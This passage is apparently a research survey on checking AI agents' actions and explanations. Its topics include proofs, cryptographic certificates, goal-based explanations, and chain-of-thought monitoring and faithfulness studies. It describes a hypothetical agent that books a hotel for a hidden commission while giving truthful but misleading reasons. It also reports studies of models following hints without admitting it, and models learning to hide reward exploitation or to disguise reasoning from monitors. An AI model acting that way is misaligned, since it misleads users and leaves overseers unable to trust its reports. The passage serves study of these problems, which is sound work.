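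The only test that drew on outside material used 12 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for attacks on agents. The attacks involved high-risk banking tools, so even without the form the server would have held all 12 for review. The full check only changed "review" to "deny". The forms described the calls truthfully, but the calls contradicted the user's task. A server could have found that contradiction by comparing the call with the task directly, so the test doesn't show that asking for an explanation adds protection. Zhu and Wang have not released their code or data, and both work for the company that maintains the software their check fits into.

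### True evidence about an old draft

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an agent that helps Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her picture and her form, Oma confirms the draft, and the agent records that the draft is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The message "passed" remains in the agent's context and is still true of the first draft. But nobody has checked the edited draft, so the message doesn't justify acting on that draft.

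In their framework, an action must cite evidence for the claims it depends on, and a cited event counts as current only if no later event has invalidated it. The application's designers decide which events invalidate which evidence. For instance, editing the form invalidates the earlier form check and Oma's confirmation. In the worked example, the agent tries to mark the second draft as ready and cites four earlier events: the choice of a UK renewal, the picture check, the form check and the confirmation. The safeguard rejects the action because the form check is no longer current. Oma also has not confirmed the new draft.

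The safeguard reads the full trace because the agent's context may contain a summary that leaves out the edit. A language model can also confuse the two drafts before any edit. Given the same context, the model in the example may report that the first draft is ready or that the second is. The safeguard accepts the first message and rejects the second, which no accepted evidence supports.

A rule based on recorded events misses changes that nobody recorded. If Oma replaces her picture and no service observes it, the old picture check still appears current. Alglave and Cousot prove that a sound safeguard may accept an action only if every state of the world that fits its observations passes the checks. If the picture could have changed unnoticed, the safeguard must look at it again or refuse the action. They worked through the example with formal tools but did not test a deployed passport service.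 An application's designers must still supply the facts, the rules and the list of invalidating events.

The other systems handle stale evidence differently. Zhu and Wang's server denies a call if any of its digests comes from an old version of the request, the rules or the call. This catches every change to the documents, but it also rejects evidence after a harmless one, such as a corrected typo. In He and Yu's system, credentials for destructive actions typically expire after five minutes, and the broker checks conditions such as traffic again just before the action. Expiry alone would miss a change within those five minutes, and traffic could still return in the short interval between the last check and the action.

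### Confirming compliance without seeing the data

All these checks need access to the underlying records. An insurer might want to confirm that the family's trip met the insurer's terms, while the family would rather not show its receipts. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes a certificate that the insurer could check without seeing the receipts or repeating the agent's work.

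The first step is to translate the specification into arithmetic, with 0 for true and any positive number for false:

- "*a* = *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)², which is 0 only if the two are equal.
- "*P* and *Q*" becomes the sum of their values, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "*P* or *Q*" becomes the product, which is 0 if at least one is 0.
- "For every line of the table" becomes a sum over the lines.
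- A comparison such as "*a* < *b*" becomes 0 if it holds and 1 if it doesn't.

Suppose the terms require that the total *T* equals the price *p* plus the fee *f*, and that the rating *r* is 7, 8, 9 or 10. The translation is

(*T* − *p* − *f*)² + (*r* − 7)²(*r* − 8)²(*r* − 9)²(*r* − 10)²

A booking with a price of 860 euros, a fee of 40 euros, a total of 900 euros and a rating of 8 gives 0, so it passes. If the agent reports a total of 890 euros, the first term is 100, and if the rating is 6, the second term is 576.

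When a claim depends on earlier steps, the data must include those steps. Gabbay's example is a table of powers in which each line points to the line it was computed from. A table with 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4 passes, but one with only 2² = 4 fails, although the equation is true, because the line it points to is missing. A running total of the family's commitments could work the same way.

The agent then uses an existing cryptographic proof system to produce a short proof that it has data for which the expression equals 0. The certificate contains this proof, the action, the public data and identifiers for the specification and the proof system's settings. In the zero-knowledge version, the proof reveals nothing about the private data except that the claim is true. Gabbay's certificates are meant to support the fourth of the four claims. Related tools called zero-knowledge virtual machines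 support the second by proving that a given program ran correctly.

Such a proof shows that some private data satisfy the specification, but the agent could have invented those data. The public part must therefore tie them to a source the insurer trusts, for example with a digest of receipts signed by the bank. It must also identify the current booking, because a certificate for an earlier version is still mathematically valid after the agent changes the booking.

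Gabbay adds that the certificate cannot show that the specification was well chosen, that the translation program has no bugs or that the proof system's settings are right. The paper is a proposal without an implementation, and it leaves questions open, including what resources it would take to produce such proofs for real agents.

In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) keep an AI system's proof private until an audit. The system returns an answer with a formal proof that the answer follows from signed inputs under published rules. The person or company that wants to use the answer has independent programs check the proof and, before acting, records a cryptographic commitment to the query, the rules, the answer, the checker's version, the time and the proof in a ledger that allows only additions. The commitment hides these items but prevents anyone from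 changing them later, so a different proof cannot be substituted at the audit.

Until then, an outsider can tell that the owner committed to something but not whether the answer complied with the rules. Avni and colleagues built examples for tax calculation, self-driving cars and recommendations. They limit the method to rules that a program can decide. It does not cover ordinary prose, whether inputs are authentic, or whether the rules are correct.

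### What a probabilistic guarantee means

Cryptographic proofs usually relax the definition of soundness to let the checker accept a false claim with at most a tiny probability. Many of these systems rely on the fact that two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree at no more than *d* points. The prover has to commit to its polynomials before the checker picks a point at random, so a false claim passes only if the checker picks one of those points. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁸ possible points, the chance is below 1 in 10³². The guarantee also assumes that nobody can break the underlying cryptography.

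This bound comes from the checker's own random choices, so unlike a failure rate estimated from test runs, it holds for every claim, including one that an attacker has designed to pass. But it applies to each attempt separately. If a false claim had a one-in-a-million chance of passing, an attacker who could try a million times would have about a 63% chance of success. Repeating the check with fresh random choices reduces the risk. Two independent checks, each with an error of one in a million, have a combined error of one in a trillion.

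Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum applied this kind of guarantee to machine learning in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They trained models to give an answer and then prove to a fixed checker that it was right. One method trained the model to imitate exchanges that the checker had accepted, and another used the checker's verdicts as a reward. They tested the approach on the greatest common divisor, and a small model learned to supply multipliers like the 4 and −5 in the earlier example.

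Their guarantee has two parts. The checker's soundness holds for every input and every model, so even a malicious model almost never gets a wrong answer accepted. The model's success rate at convincing the checker of correct answers is an average over inputs like those used in training, and it may fall on unfamiliar ones. Suppose one model gives correct answers 95% of the time without proofs, and another gives correct answers with accepted proofs 95% of the time. Users of the first can't tell which answers are wrong, while users of the second can rely on the accepted answers and look elsewhere for the remaining 5%. This works only for tasks that have a sound checker.

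## Explanations that cite the agent's goals

A family that asks why the agent booked a particular hotel usually expects an answer that names a goal, such as "because you wanted to spend at most 2,000 euros". Anyone can check such an answer if they have a written list of the goals, a record of the facts and a model of what each action would have led to. No paper proposes the following four tests as a set, but they bring together conditions on which several published methods rely. An explanation of the form "I did A because of goal G" should pass all of them:

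1. The facts it cites are true.
2. G is among the goals that people gave the agent.
3. The facts and G together support A.
4. If it includes a claim about an alternative B, that claim is true.

Suppose the family has committed 1,100 euros and needs one more night. The agent explains: "I booked the Garden for 800 euros because you set a limit of 2,000 and had already committed 1,100. The Station, at 950, would have broken the limit." The records confirm the three amounts and the limit is in the family's terms. The Garden brings the total to 1,900 euros and the Station would have brought it to 2,050, so the explanation passes every test. Small changes make it fail them one at a time:

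| Test | A version that fails it |
|---|---|
| True facts | The agent gives the Garden's price as 780 euros. |
| Stated goal | The agent cites the family's wish for a quiet street, which is not in the terms. |
| Support | The agent cites the spending limit and the Garden's rating of 8. Both are correct, but the rating has no bearing on spending. |
| Alternative | The agent adds that the Harbour, at 880 euros, would also have broken the limit. The total would have been 1,980. |

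The third test depends on how much support the goal is supposed to give the action. The 900-euro limit permits the Garden, but it also permits any other room within that price, so it can't explain why the agent picked the Garden. A goal such as "find the cheapest room" can single out one action.

An explanation, like a certificate, can pass the check whatever the agent's motive was. If the agent booked the Garden for the commission, the explanation would be wrong only about why the agent booked it.

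### Ranked rules

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, describe a robot that shops for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them, and it is physically able to walk out without paying. It has two rules, written in a version of temporal logic (the notation for conditions on whole traces):

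- Never leave the shop holding an object you have not bought.
- Leave the shop holding every object.

The robot counts the objects for which each rule fails. The rule against stealing has the higher priority, so the robot compares plans by the number of stolen objects and uses the second rule only to break ties.

| Plan | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
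| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch and take both | 1 | 0 |

The first two plans tie for best, and the robot buys the glasses. A user can then ask why some statement about the robot's behaviour is true. The program that answers works through the possible cases:

1. If the statement is false, the program corrects it. Asked why it didn't buy anything, the robot replies that it bought the glasses.
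2. If no possible plan would have made the statement false, the robot replies that the alternative was impossible. It gives this answer when asked why it didn't buy everything.
3. Otherwise the program constructs a plan that would have made the statement false and compares the violations with those of the actual plan.

When the user asks why it didn't leave with everything, the robot replies that it could have, but only by breaking a more important rule. If the user asks for details, the robot describes the plan in which it buys the watch and takes both objects, and explains that taking the unpaid glasses is worse than leaving the watch behind.

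When asked why it bought the glasses, the robot says that it could have bought the watch without breaking a more important rule. A fair answer compares the action with the best plan that avoids it. The robot could also have avoided buying the glasses by leaving with nothing, which would have been worse. If the program had compared the purchase only with that plan, its claim would have been true and would have passed the fourth test, but the user might have concluded that the rules favoured the glasses over the watch.

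Kasenberg and colleagues also translate the formulas into ordinary English, and tested the resulting dialogues with 89 people recruited online. Participants found these dialogues easier to understand than either vague answers or answers with barely translated formulas, and agreed more strongly that they understood how the robot makes decisions. They also trusted the robot more than participants who saw the barely translated formulas did, but the difference in trust between these dialogues and the vague answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The study did not ask participants to predict the robot's next action, so the ratings of understanding show only how well people felt they understood it.

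The method assumes that every action has one known result. When results depend on chance, a good decision may lead to a bad result, and Kasenberg and colleagues leave open how an agent should explain that.

### Beliefs, desires and preferences

Many agent programs follow the belief–desire–intention design, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of how people decide what to do. Such a program stores the information it treats as true (beliefs), its goals (desires) and the actions it has committed to (intentions). Designers often arrange the goals in a tree, where some goals require the agent to carry out every branch below them and others let it choose one.

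Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses an agent that wants coffee. It has three options:

- The kitchen has free coffee of low quality. The agent needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's.
- Ann's office has decent free coffee, but Ann must be there.
- The shop has good coffee, which costs money.

The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. A colleague's card was also available and the agent had money, but Ann was out. If someone asks why it fetched its own card, the full explanation has six parts:

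- **Desire:** it wanted kitchen coffee.
- **Beliefs:** it had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office.
- **Preferences:** it preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Most of this is irrelevant to someone who wants to know why the agent didn't borrow a card. Winikoff therefore answers the contrastive question "why A and not B?" by finding the lowest goal in the tree that both actions serve, which is where the agent had to choose between them. Goals and conditions further up apply to both actions, so the program drops them. It also drops the preconditions of earlier actions, because Winikoff assumes the person would have asked about those if they had been surprising.

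Both ways of getting a card serve the goal of having one for the kitchen. When someone asks why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent therefore gives only two of the six parts: it had its own card, and it preferred to use it. If someone asks why the agent fetched its card instead of going to the shop, the same rules keep all six parts because the two actions divide at the top of the tree. When the person names no alternative, the program includes every part that is relevant to at least one possible alternative.

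Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones. The median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant once the full ones had more than about ten parts.

The results with people were mixed. After excluding unreliable responses, Winikoff compared three groups totalling 104 participants. The groups received full, contrastive or no explanations of a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three scenarios.

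- **Trust:** participants trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, the medians were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone, although elsewhere in the paper the two figures for full explanations are the other way round.
- **Preference:** participants preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others. There was no significant preference in the remaining two.
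- **Perceived quality:** there was no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation.
- **Comparison with no explanation:** neither kind significantly increased trust. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none.

In one scenario where people preferred the full version, the contrastive explanation compared flipping a pancake with a spatula to tossing it in the air, and left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that participants may not have had tossing in mind, and recommends letting users name the alternative. Since both systems were trustworthy, the study doesn't show whether explanations help people notice a bad decision.

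Another problem is that the method infers preferences only from the agent's choices. If two options were available and the agent took one, the program reports that the agent preferred it, even if the agent chose at random. "I preferred my own card" then only restates the choice, so checking it against the facts can't show it to be false. Designers can avoid this by recording the value of each option in the tree beforehand, for example that kitchen coffee is free and shop coffee is not.

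A fuller record would help with the first two tests as well. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 questions that a description of such an agent should answer, including which desire an intention fulfils, which beliefs led to a desire and which states the agent held at a given time. If the agent writes this record while it acts, a checker can compare a later explanation with the beliefs and goals the agent had when it acted.

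### Arguments about competing duties

A strict ranking of rules is too simple for some decisions, because a large benefit under one duty may justify a small violation of another. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) studies a robot that looks after an elderly person. In its example, the robot has reminded the patient to take medication and the patient has refused. The robot can now charge its battery, look for another task, notify an overseer immediately or warn the patient that it will notify the overseer. It could also remind the patient again or try to engage them, but neither action fulfils any duty in this situation.

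Each action gets a score for each of seven duties. Positive numbers mean that the action fulfils the duty and negative numbers that it violates it. Four of the duties matter here:

| Action | Stay ready for work | Minimise harm | Do the patient good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Charge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

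The robot compares actions in pairs using ten clauses, each of which sets minimum differences between their scores. Under one clause, the robot prefers an action that is at least one point better on harm, provided it is no more than two points worse on the patient's good and stays within limits on two duties that don't appear in the table. Readiness and autonomy don't matter under this clause. Warning is two points better than charging on harm and equal on the patient's good, so the robot prefers warning. Under another clause, it prefers warning to notifying because the two differ only in autonomy, which warning violates less.

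To explain the result, Liao and colleagues treat each action as an argument that the robot should do it because its consequences are acceptable. If a clause ranks one action above another, the argument for the higher-ranked action attacks the argument for the other. An argument is accepted if nothing attacks it or if other accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. Nothing attacks the argument for warning, and it defeats the other three. The explanation for not charging is that reducing harm outweighs staying ready for work, even with some loss of the patient's autonomy. The explanation omits the patient's good because warning and charging score the same on it.

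The same method can settle conflicting facts. Suppose the robot's sensors report that the battery is both low and full, and also that it is abnormal. Under one rule, a low reading means the battery is not full. Under another, a full reading means it is not low, but only if the battery is normal. The second rule doesn't apply here, so the robot accepts that the battery is low and can explain why it ignored the full reading. This supports the first test, although the explanation would be false if the accepted reading were wrong.

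Liao and colleagues prove that their arguments justify exactly the actions that the robot's own comparison could rank first. However, the explanation does not include where the clauses came from. The robot learned them from ethicists' judgements about pairs of actions, and the scores come from a decision tree built from an ethicist's examples. If the patient's daughter asks why harm should outweigh autonomy, she cannot find the cases behind that clause in the explanation. Liao and colleagues leave linking explanations to those cases for future work.

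### The fewest facts that show an action is best

When outcomes depend on chance, designers often express goals as rewards in a Markov decision process (a model that gives the probability of each action's results). The best action is the one with the highest expected total reward. An agent's report that its action makes some valuable outcome most likely can be true without showing that the action is best, because another action may have a higher expected total reward.

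In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) split the expected total reward into terms, each a reward multiplied by the number of times the agent can expect to receive it. An explanation is sufficient if the terms it cites prove that the action is best even when every other term gets the lowest possible reward. It is minimal if no smaller set of terms would be sufficient.

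Suppose a program recommends two courses to a student. Taking them gives the student a 90% chance of completing enough electives, worth 100 points, and an 80% chance of covering enough subject areas, worth 20. The expected total is 90 + 16 = 106. If the best other pair of courses has an expected total of 85, the fact about electives is sufficient to explain the recommendation, because 90 exceeds 85 even if the student gains nothing for subject areas. If the other pair has an expected total of 95, the explanation needs both facts.

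No sufficient explanation exists for an action that is not the best, which gives the third test its strongest form. The action's terms add up to less than the best action's total, so no selection of them can prove that it is the best.

Khan and colleagues applied the method to a course-advising model based on the records of 14,000 students, and to a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands. For course advice, 134 of 182 explanations needed one term and the other 48 needed two, out of a possible four. The handwashing explanations needed between two and six terms out of a possible 19. Explanations tended to need more terms when the competing actions were close in value. In the course model, the competing action's value averaged 46% of the recommended action's when one term was enough, and 81% when two were necessary.

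A short explanation of this kind is still not a certificate that a student could check alone. The student sees the probability of completing the electives, but would need the model and the values of the other actions to confirm that this probability is enough to make the recommended action the best one.

### Making explainability a requirement

The methods so far produce an explanation after someone asks. A designer may also want to guarantee that an explanation will always be available. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) shows how to write this requirement as a formal condition on the whole system.

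Their example is a simplified hiring process. In each round, an applicant applies with a job field and a gender, and the recruiter chooses a preferred combination at the same time. The applicant gets an offer if the two match. Whenever there is no offer, there must be a combination of attributes that the applicant knows could have led to one.

Here, the applicant "knows" a statement exactly when it is true in every run that has looked the same to the applicant so far. "Could have led to" refers to the runs that differ as little as possible from the actual one. The requirement compares several runs, so it is a hyperproperty, like the secrecy goals discussed earlier.

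Suppose a woman applies for a job in IT, but the recruiter wanted a woman for sales. In one version of the system, she sees the recruiter's preference after the decision, so she knows that an application for sales would have succeeded. In the other, the preference stays hidden. She can't tell this case from one in which the recruiter wanted an accountant, so she knows only that she should have done something differently. Only the first version meets the requirement, although the recruiter makes the same decisions in both.

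Finkbeiner and Siber define several variants. In a weaker one, the applicant need only know that some change would have helped, not which change. A more general one also allows explanations based on factors outside the applicant's control, such as the recruiter having a different preference. An external one concerns whether the recruiter could explain the outcome.

Designers can also exclude changes that an applicant could not reasonably make. If the applicant's gender must stay fixed, even the version with visible preferences fails the original requirement, because sometimes only a change of gender would have led to an offer. The recruiter can still meet the external requirement.

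Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a program can check such requirements for any system with finitely many states. Their method could be extremely slow for complicated requirements, since its worst-case running time is a tower of exponentials that grows as "knows" and "would have" are nested more deeply. The requirements in the hiring example have little nesting. Finkbeiner and Siber have not yet built a practical tool.

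Such a requirement can conflict with secrecy. If the travel agent must tell every hotel it rejects what price it would have accepted, the hotels can learn the limit the family wanted to hide. The family would have to decide who is entitled to an explanation and how much it may reveal.

### When such explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reports the factors that produced the choice. The explanations of the shopping robot, the coffee agent, the care robot and the course adviser all come from the goals, rules or rewards that each agent is supposed to use. They are faithful by construction only if the agent chose by the same explicit rules that the explanation cites.

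Kasenberg and colleagues explicitly assume that the robot computed the best plan under its rules and carried it out. Suppose someone replaces the planner with a neural network trained to buy whatever is nearest the door, and the glasses happen to be nearest. The robot still buys the glasses and leaves. The program that answers questions works from the rules, the actions and the model of the shop, so its answers stay the same and still pass all four tests. But the rule against stealing had no influence on the network. A shopkeeper who relied on the explanation might therefore expect, without good reason, that the robot would leave empty-handed when it has no money.

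The explanation must also use the same version of the rules and the same facts that the agent used. If the agent chose a hotel from last week's prices and the explanation cites today's, the explanation may pass all the tests and still give the wrong reason for the choice.

Even when the agent follows its rules, they may not fully explain its choice. The shopping robot's rules explain why it stole nothing, but not why it bought the glasses instead of the watch. Something in the planner broke the tie. The coffee agent's preferences have the same gap unless its designers recorded them in advance. The agent may also never have compared its choice with the alternative in the explanation, because a program can construct that alternative after the user asks. The explanation then correctly gives the standard by which the agent chose, but not the steps of its computation. People who ask about goals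 usually want to know the standard.

The care robot meets the condition most clearly, because the arguments use the same scores and clauses as its decision procedure, and Liao and colleagues proved that the results match. Matching results would not be enough alone, because a neural network could make the same choices for different reasons, at least in the situations tested.

A language model does not choose actions by applying a list of ranked rules, even if its prompt contains one. A program could still use these methods to produce valid justifications for the model's actions, but they would not establish the model's reasons. Determining whether the model's own account is more reliable requires separate evidence.

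Designers can make part of the choice explicit instead. Suppose a language model proposes three hotels, and a short program books the cheapest one with a rating of at least 7. "Of the three, it was the cheapest with a rating of at least 7" would faithfully explain the program's choice, but not why the model proposed those three. If the model left out a cheaper hotel that pays no commission, the explanation would be accurate and the family would still have paid too much.

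## Whether a justification states the agent's real reasons

Suppose the travel agent has committed 900 euros of the family's 2,000 and needs a room for one more night. The Belvedere charges 260 euros, has a recorded rating of 7 and pays the agency a commission. The Linden charges 180 euros, has a rating of 9 and pays no commission. The agent picks the Belvedere for the commission and hands the booking to a separate theorem prover, which has no information about commissions. The prover shows that the total will be 1,160 euros, that the rating is high enough and that nobody new will receive the passport. All three statements are true, and the checker accepts the proof.

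The family pays 80 euros more for a lower-rated hotel. If they ask why, the agent can truthfully answer that the Belvedere meets the budget and rating terms, without giving its real reason. In Ciliberto and colleagues' design, the client sees a log of the agent's calls but not its reasoning, so nothing the family can read mentions the commission.

### Do the reasons matter?

One could reply that the family got what it asked for and has no grounds for complaint. The argument goes like this:

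1. The specification covers everything that matters to the family.
2. A proof shows that each of the agent's actions meets the specification.
3. Therefore the agent's motives make no difference to anything that matters to the family.

The conclusion follows only if premise 1 means that the family is indifferent between all the actions its terms permit, not just that the terms rule out every unacceptable outcome. The family may find both hotels acceptable and still prefer the cheaper one with the better rating, so in this case premise 1 is false.

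The family could add a clause that requires the cheapest qualifying room. The agent would then need evidence about every other room, and it could still favour a partner when choosing between rooms of the same price or choosing a restaurant. Each new clause removes some of this freedom, but somebody has to write it and the agent has to prove that it complies. To leave the agent no choice, the family would have to make every decision in advance.

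Premise 2 depends on the assumptions behind the proofs, such as the assumption that the tool models include everything that can happen. Suppose the booking model omits a fee that one hotel in a thousand collects at the desk. An agent that gains nothing from the fee will rarely book that hotel, but an agent that earns a share of it may book there every time. The theorem covers malicious agents as long as its assumptions hold, but if an assumption fails, the damage can depend heavily on the agent's motives.

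Knowing the agent's reasons also helps to predict what it will do in cases the specification doesn't cover. The booking is the same whether the agent chose the Belvedere for the commission or because it is near the station. But only the first reason should lead the family to expect it to favour the agency's partners for airport transfers too.

Defenders of proofs can answer that a proof is valid whether or not anyone can interpret the agent correctly. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that people have always cooperated without knowing one another's intentions, because they could rely on contracts and institutions that enforce them. A judgement about motives can be wrong, and an agency that knows its clients look for bad motives can train its agent to write innocent-looking reasoning.

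This answer is convincing for the clauses the parties have written, but it doesn't help a family choose between two agents that would both comply with every clause. People who hire a human travel agent rely on both a contract and what they know of the agent's character. Reliable evidence about an AI agent's reasons would be useful in the same way.

### Monitoring and certifying

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can monitor this text for signs of trouble, such as the sentence "the Belvedere pays us a commission".

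Yanglet and colleagues distinguish monitoring from certifying. A monitor needs observations good enough to detect or suspect misconduct, while a certifier needs enough checkable evidence to establish that the agent has met its obligations. A checker blocks an action unless it receives a valid proof, whereas a monitor lets the action go ahead unless it finds something suspicious. A monitor therefore protects the family only to the extent that bad motives tend to appear in the text.

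On the other hand, a monitor can detect problems that nobody thought to specify. In the commission case, the proof is correct, so checking it will never raise an alarm, but a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might. Yanglet and colleagues accept that monitoring is useful, but they don't treat the absence of an alarm as authorisation for an action.

### Testing whether the reasoning mentions a hint

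Researchers usually can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they supply a reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness more generally. In one example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and calls this generous. The researchers then insert the word "secretly" and ask the model again. The new explanation counts as faithful if it mentions "secretly" when the word changed the model's decision, and leaves it out when it didn't. Most hint experiments test only the first half of this definition, because they examine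 only cases where the answer changed.

Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than the faithful ones, so length does not indicate faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for the commission case, because an agency could reward its agent for profitable bookings without teaching it to discuss them.

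Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted it better than model size did. Models acknowledged "consistency" hints least often, 35.5% of the time, and hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9% of the time.

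The rates also depend on the scoring method. Young applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On hints about the user's opinion, some of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than chance. A single faithfulness figure for a model therefore means little without a description of the test that produced it.

The gap between the reasoning and the final answer was larger. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the answers. Keywords are a crude measure, because a model can mention a hint without saying that it followed it. Still, the result suggests that a family reading only the agent's final message would miss much of what a monitor could find in the reasoning.

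Randomness complicates all these tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. Some switches to the hinted answer would have happened without the hint, so a careful study also measures how often the model chooses that answer when given no hint.

### Hints that take work to follow

Choosing a hotel because it pays a commission takes almost no reasoning, so a model could pick the partner hotel before it writes anything, and its chain of thought would then only rationalise the choice. A more complicated scheme might require calculations that the model can't do without writing them down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues argued in 2025 that monitoring the chain of thought should work much better in such cases, because the model needs the text to carry out its plan. They tested the idea only on Google's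 Gemini models.

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) repeated the test on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simple hint gave a wrong answer in a tag next to the question, while a complex hint gave a rule from which the model had to compute the wrong answer. The questions were filtered so that each model received 60 science questions it could usually answer correctly without help. This matters because a model that can't answer a question has more reason to follow a hint. In a check on one Gemini model, the filter roughly halved how often it followed complex hints.

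All eleven models followed simple hints more often than chance. Dhoot and colleagues measured unfaithfulness as the rate at which a model followed a hint without mentioning it, minus the rate at which it chose the same answer with no hint. With simple hints, this ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. The highest figure was 17, for Qwen3.5-122B, although that model received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but almost always mentioned them.

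These results support the idea that monitoring works better against complicated schemes, but the experiment can't show why. A model may ignore a complex hint because it can't work out the answer silently, or because it becomes less willing to follow the hint after reasoning about it.

Dhoot and colleagues also measured how much each model needed written reasoning to decode different hints. Without it, the same puzzle could be easy for one model and nearly impossible for another. Written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on multi-digit multiplication by 44 to 56 percentage points, but Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12. A developer therefore can't assume that if one model needs written reasoning for a task, its successor will too.

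More encouragingly, models often mentioned these hints even when they didn't need to write anything down. For every model and type of hint, the rate of following the hint without mentioning it was at most 30%. However, the test didn't reward models for hiding the hint. Dhoot and colleagues warn that this openness could disappear if developers trained a model against a monitor, because earlier research found that such training can teach a model to disguise its reasoning while still misbehaving.

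Ordinary training may also affect openness. Dhoot and colleagues tested four versions of OLMo-3, saved at successive stages of its training. The version trained to imitate example answers followed hints most often but was the most open about it. It often derived the right answer, noted that the hint gave a different one, and wrote that it was going with the hint. The next stage trained the model on people's or models' preferences between answers. After that stage, the model followed hints less often, but when it followed one, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present that answer as its own conclusion. A last stage of reinforcement learning reduced hint-following further without restoring the openness. The study tested a single family of models, so other training methods may have different effects.

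### Whether explanations predict behaviour

An explanation that leaves something out may still help people predict what an agent will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this by asking other language models to predict how a model would respond to altered versions of a question, with and without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and explanations from the best-performing models corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models.

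This is the best evidence here that a model's stated reasons can help where a specification is silent. But if a family would mispredict 30 of an agent's next 100 choices, correcting a third of those mistakes would still leave 20, and some explanations are misleading. When asked whether to swerve to avoid pedestrians, one model gave an explanation that contradicted the choice it made when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

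An average improvement also offers limited protection against a dishonest agency. The models in the test had no particular reason to mislead the predictor about the altered questions. An agent trained to earn commissions might explain most of its choices accurately but leave out the commission whenever it affected the choice.

### Comparing explanations with the computation inside

If an explanation never mentions a hint, the computation that produced the explanation may not have used the hint, or it may have used it without naming it. Reading more transcripts can't show which happened, so some researchers examine the network itself.

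Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told small language models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. On 2,116 questions, this made three models give that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the study's four models named the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the explanations drew on the model's internal information about the expert's choice. A network represents information as long lists of numbers, and researchers can look for a pattern in them that tracks a particular fact. In one model, a pattern tracked the expert's choice very closely, and changing it shifted the explanation. When Eftekharizadeh fitted a pattern to scrambled labels, so that it no longer corresponded to the expert's choice, changing it still had 61% to 76% of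 the same effect. Most of the shift therefore didn't depend on what the pattern was supposed to represent, and isn't good evidence that the explanation used the information.

None of the methods passed its control in the three main models. The fourth model passed one test, but the changes made to its network differed in size from those in the control, so the comparison wasn't fair. Eftekharizadeh concludes that a link between the explanation and the original cause is "not established". The explanations might still depend on the information in a way these methods can't detect.

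Training may link a model's explanations to its actual behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions such as "If the hint were removed, how would your answer change?" They took the correct answers from the model's behaviour before training and added a penalty to limit changes in that behaviour. It still changed a little, so some of the training answers no longer described the model. On those questions, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time in a test with hints, 82% in a test of whether it flattered users, and 63% in a test of when it refused requests. A model that had only memorised its training answers would have described its old behaviour.

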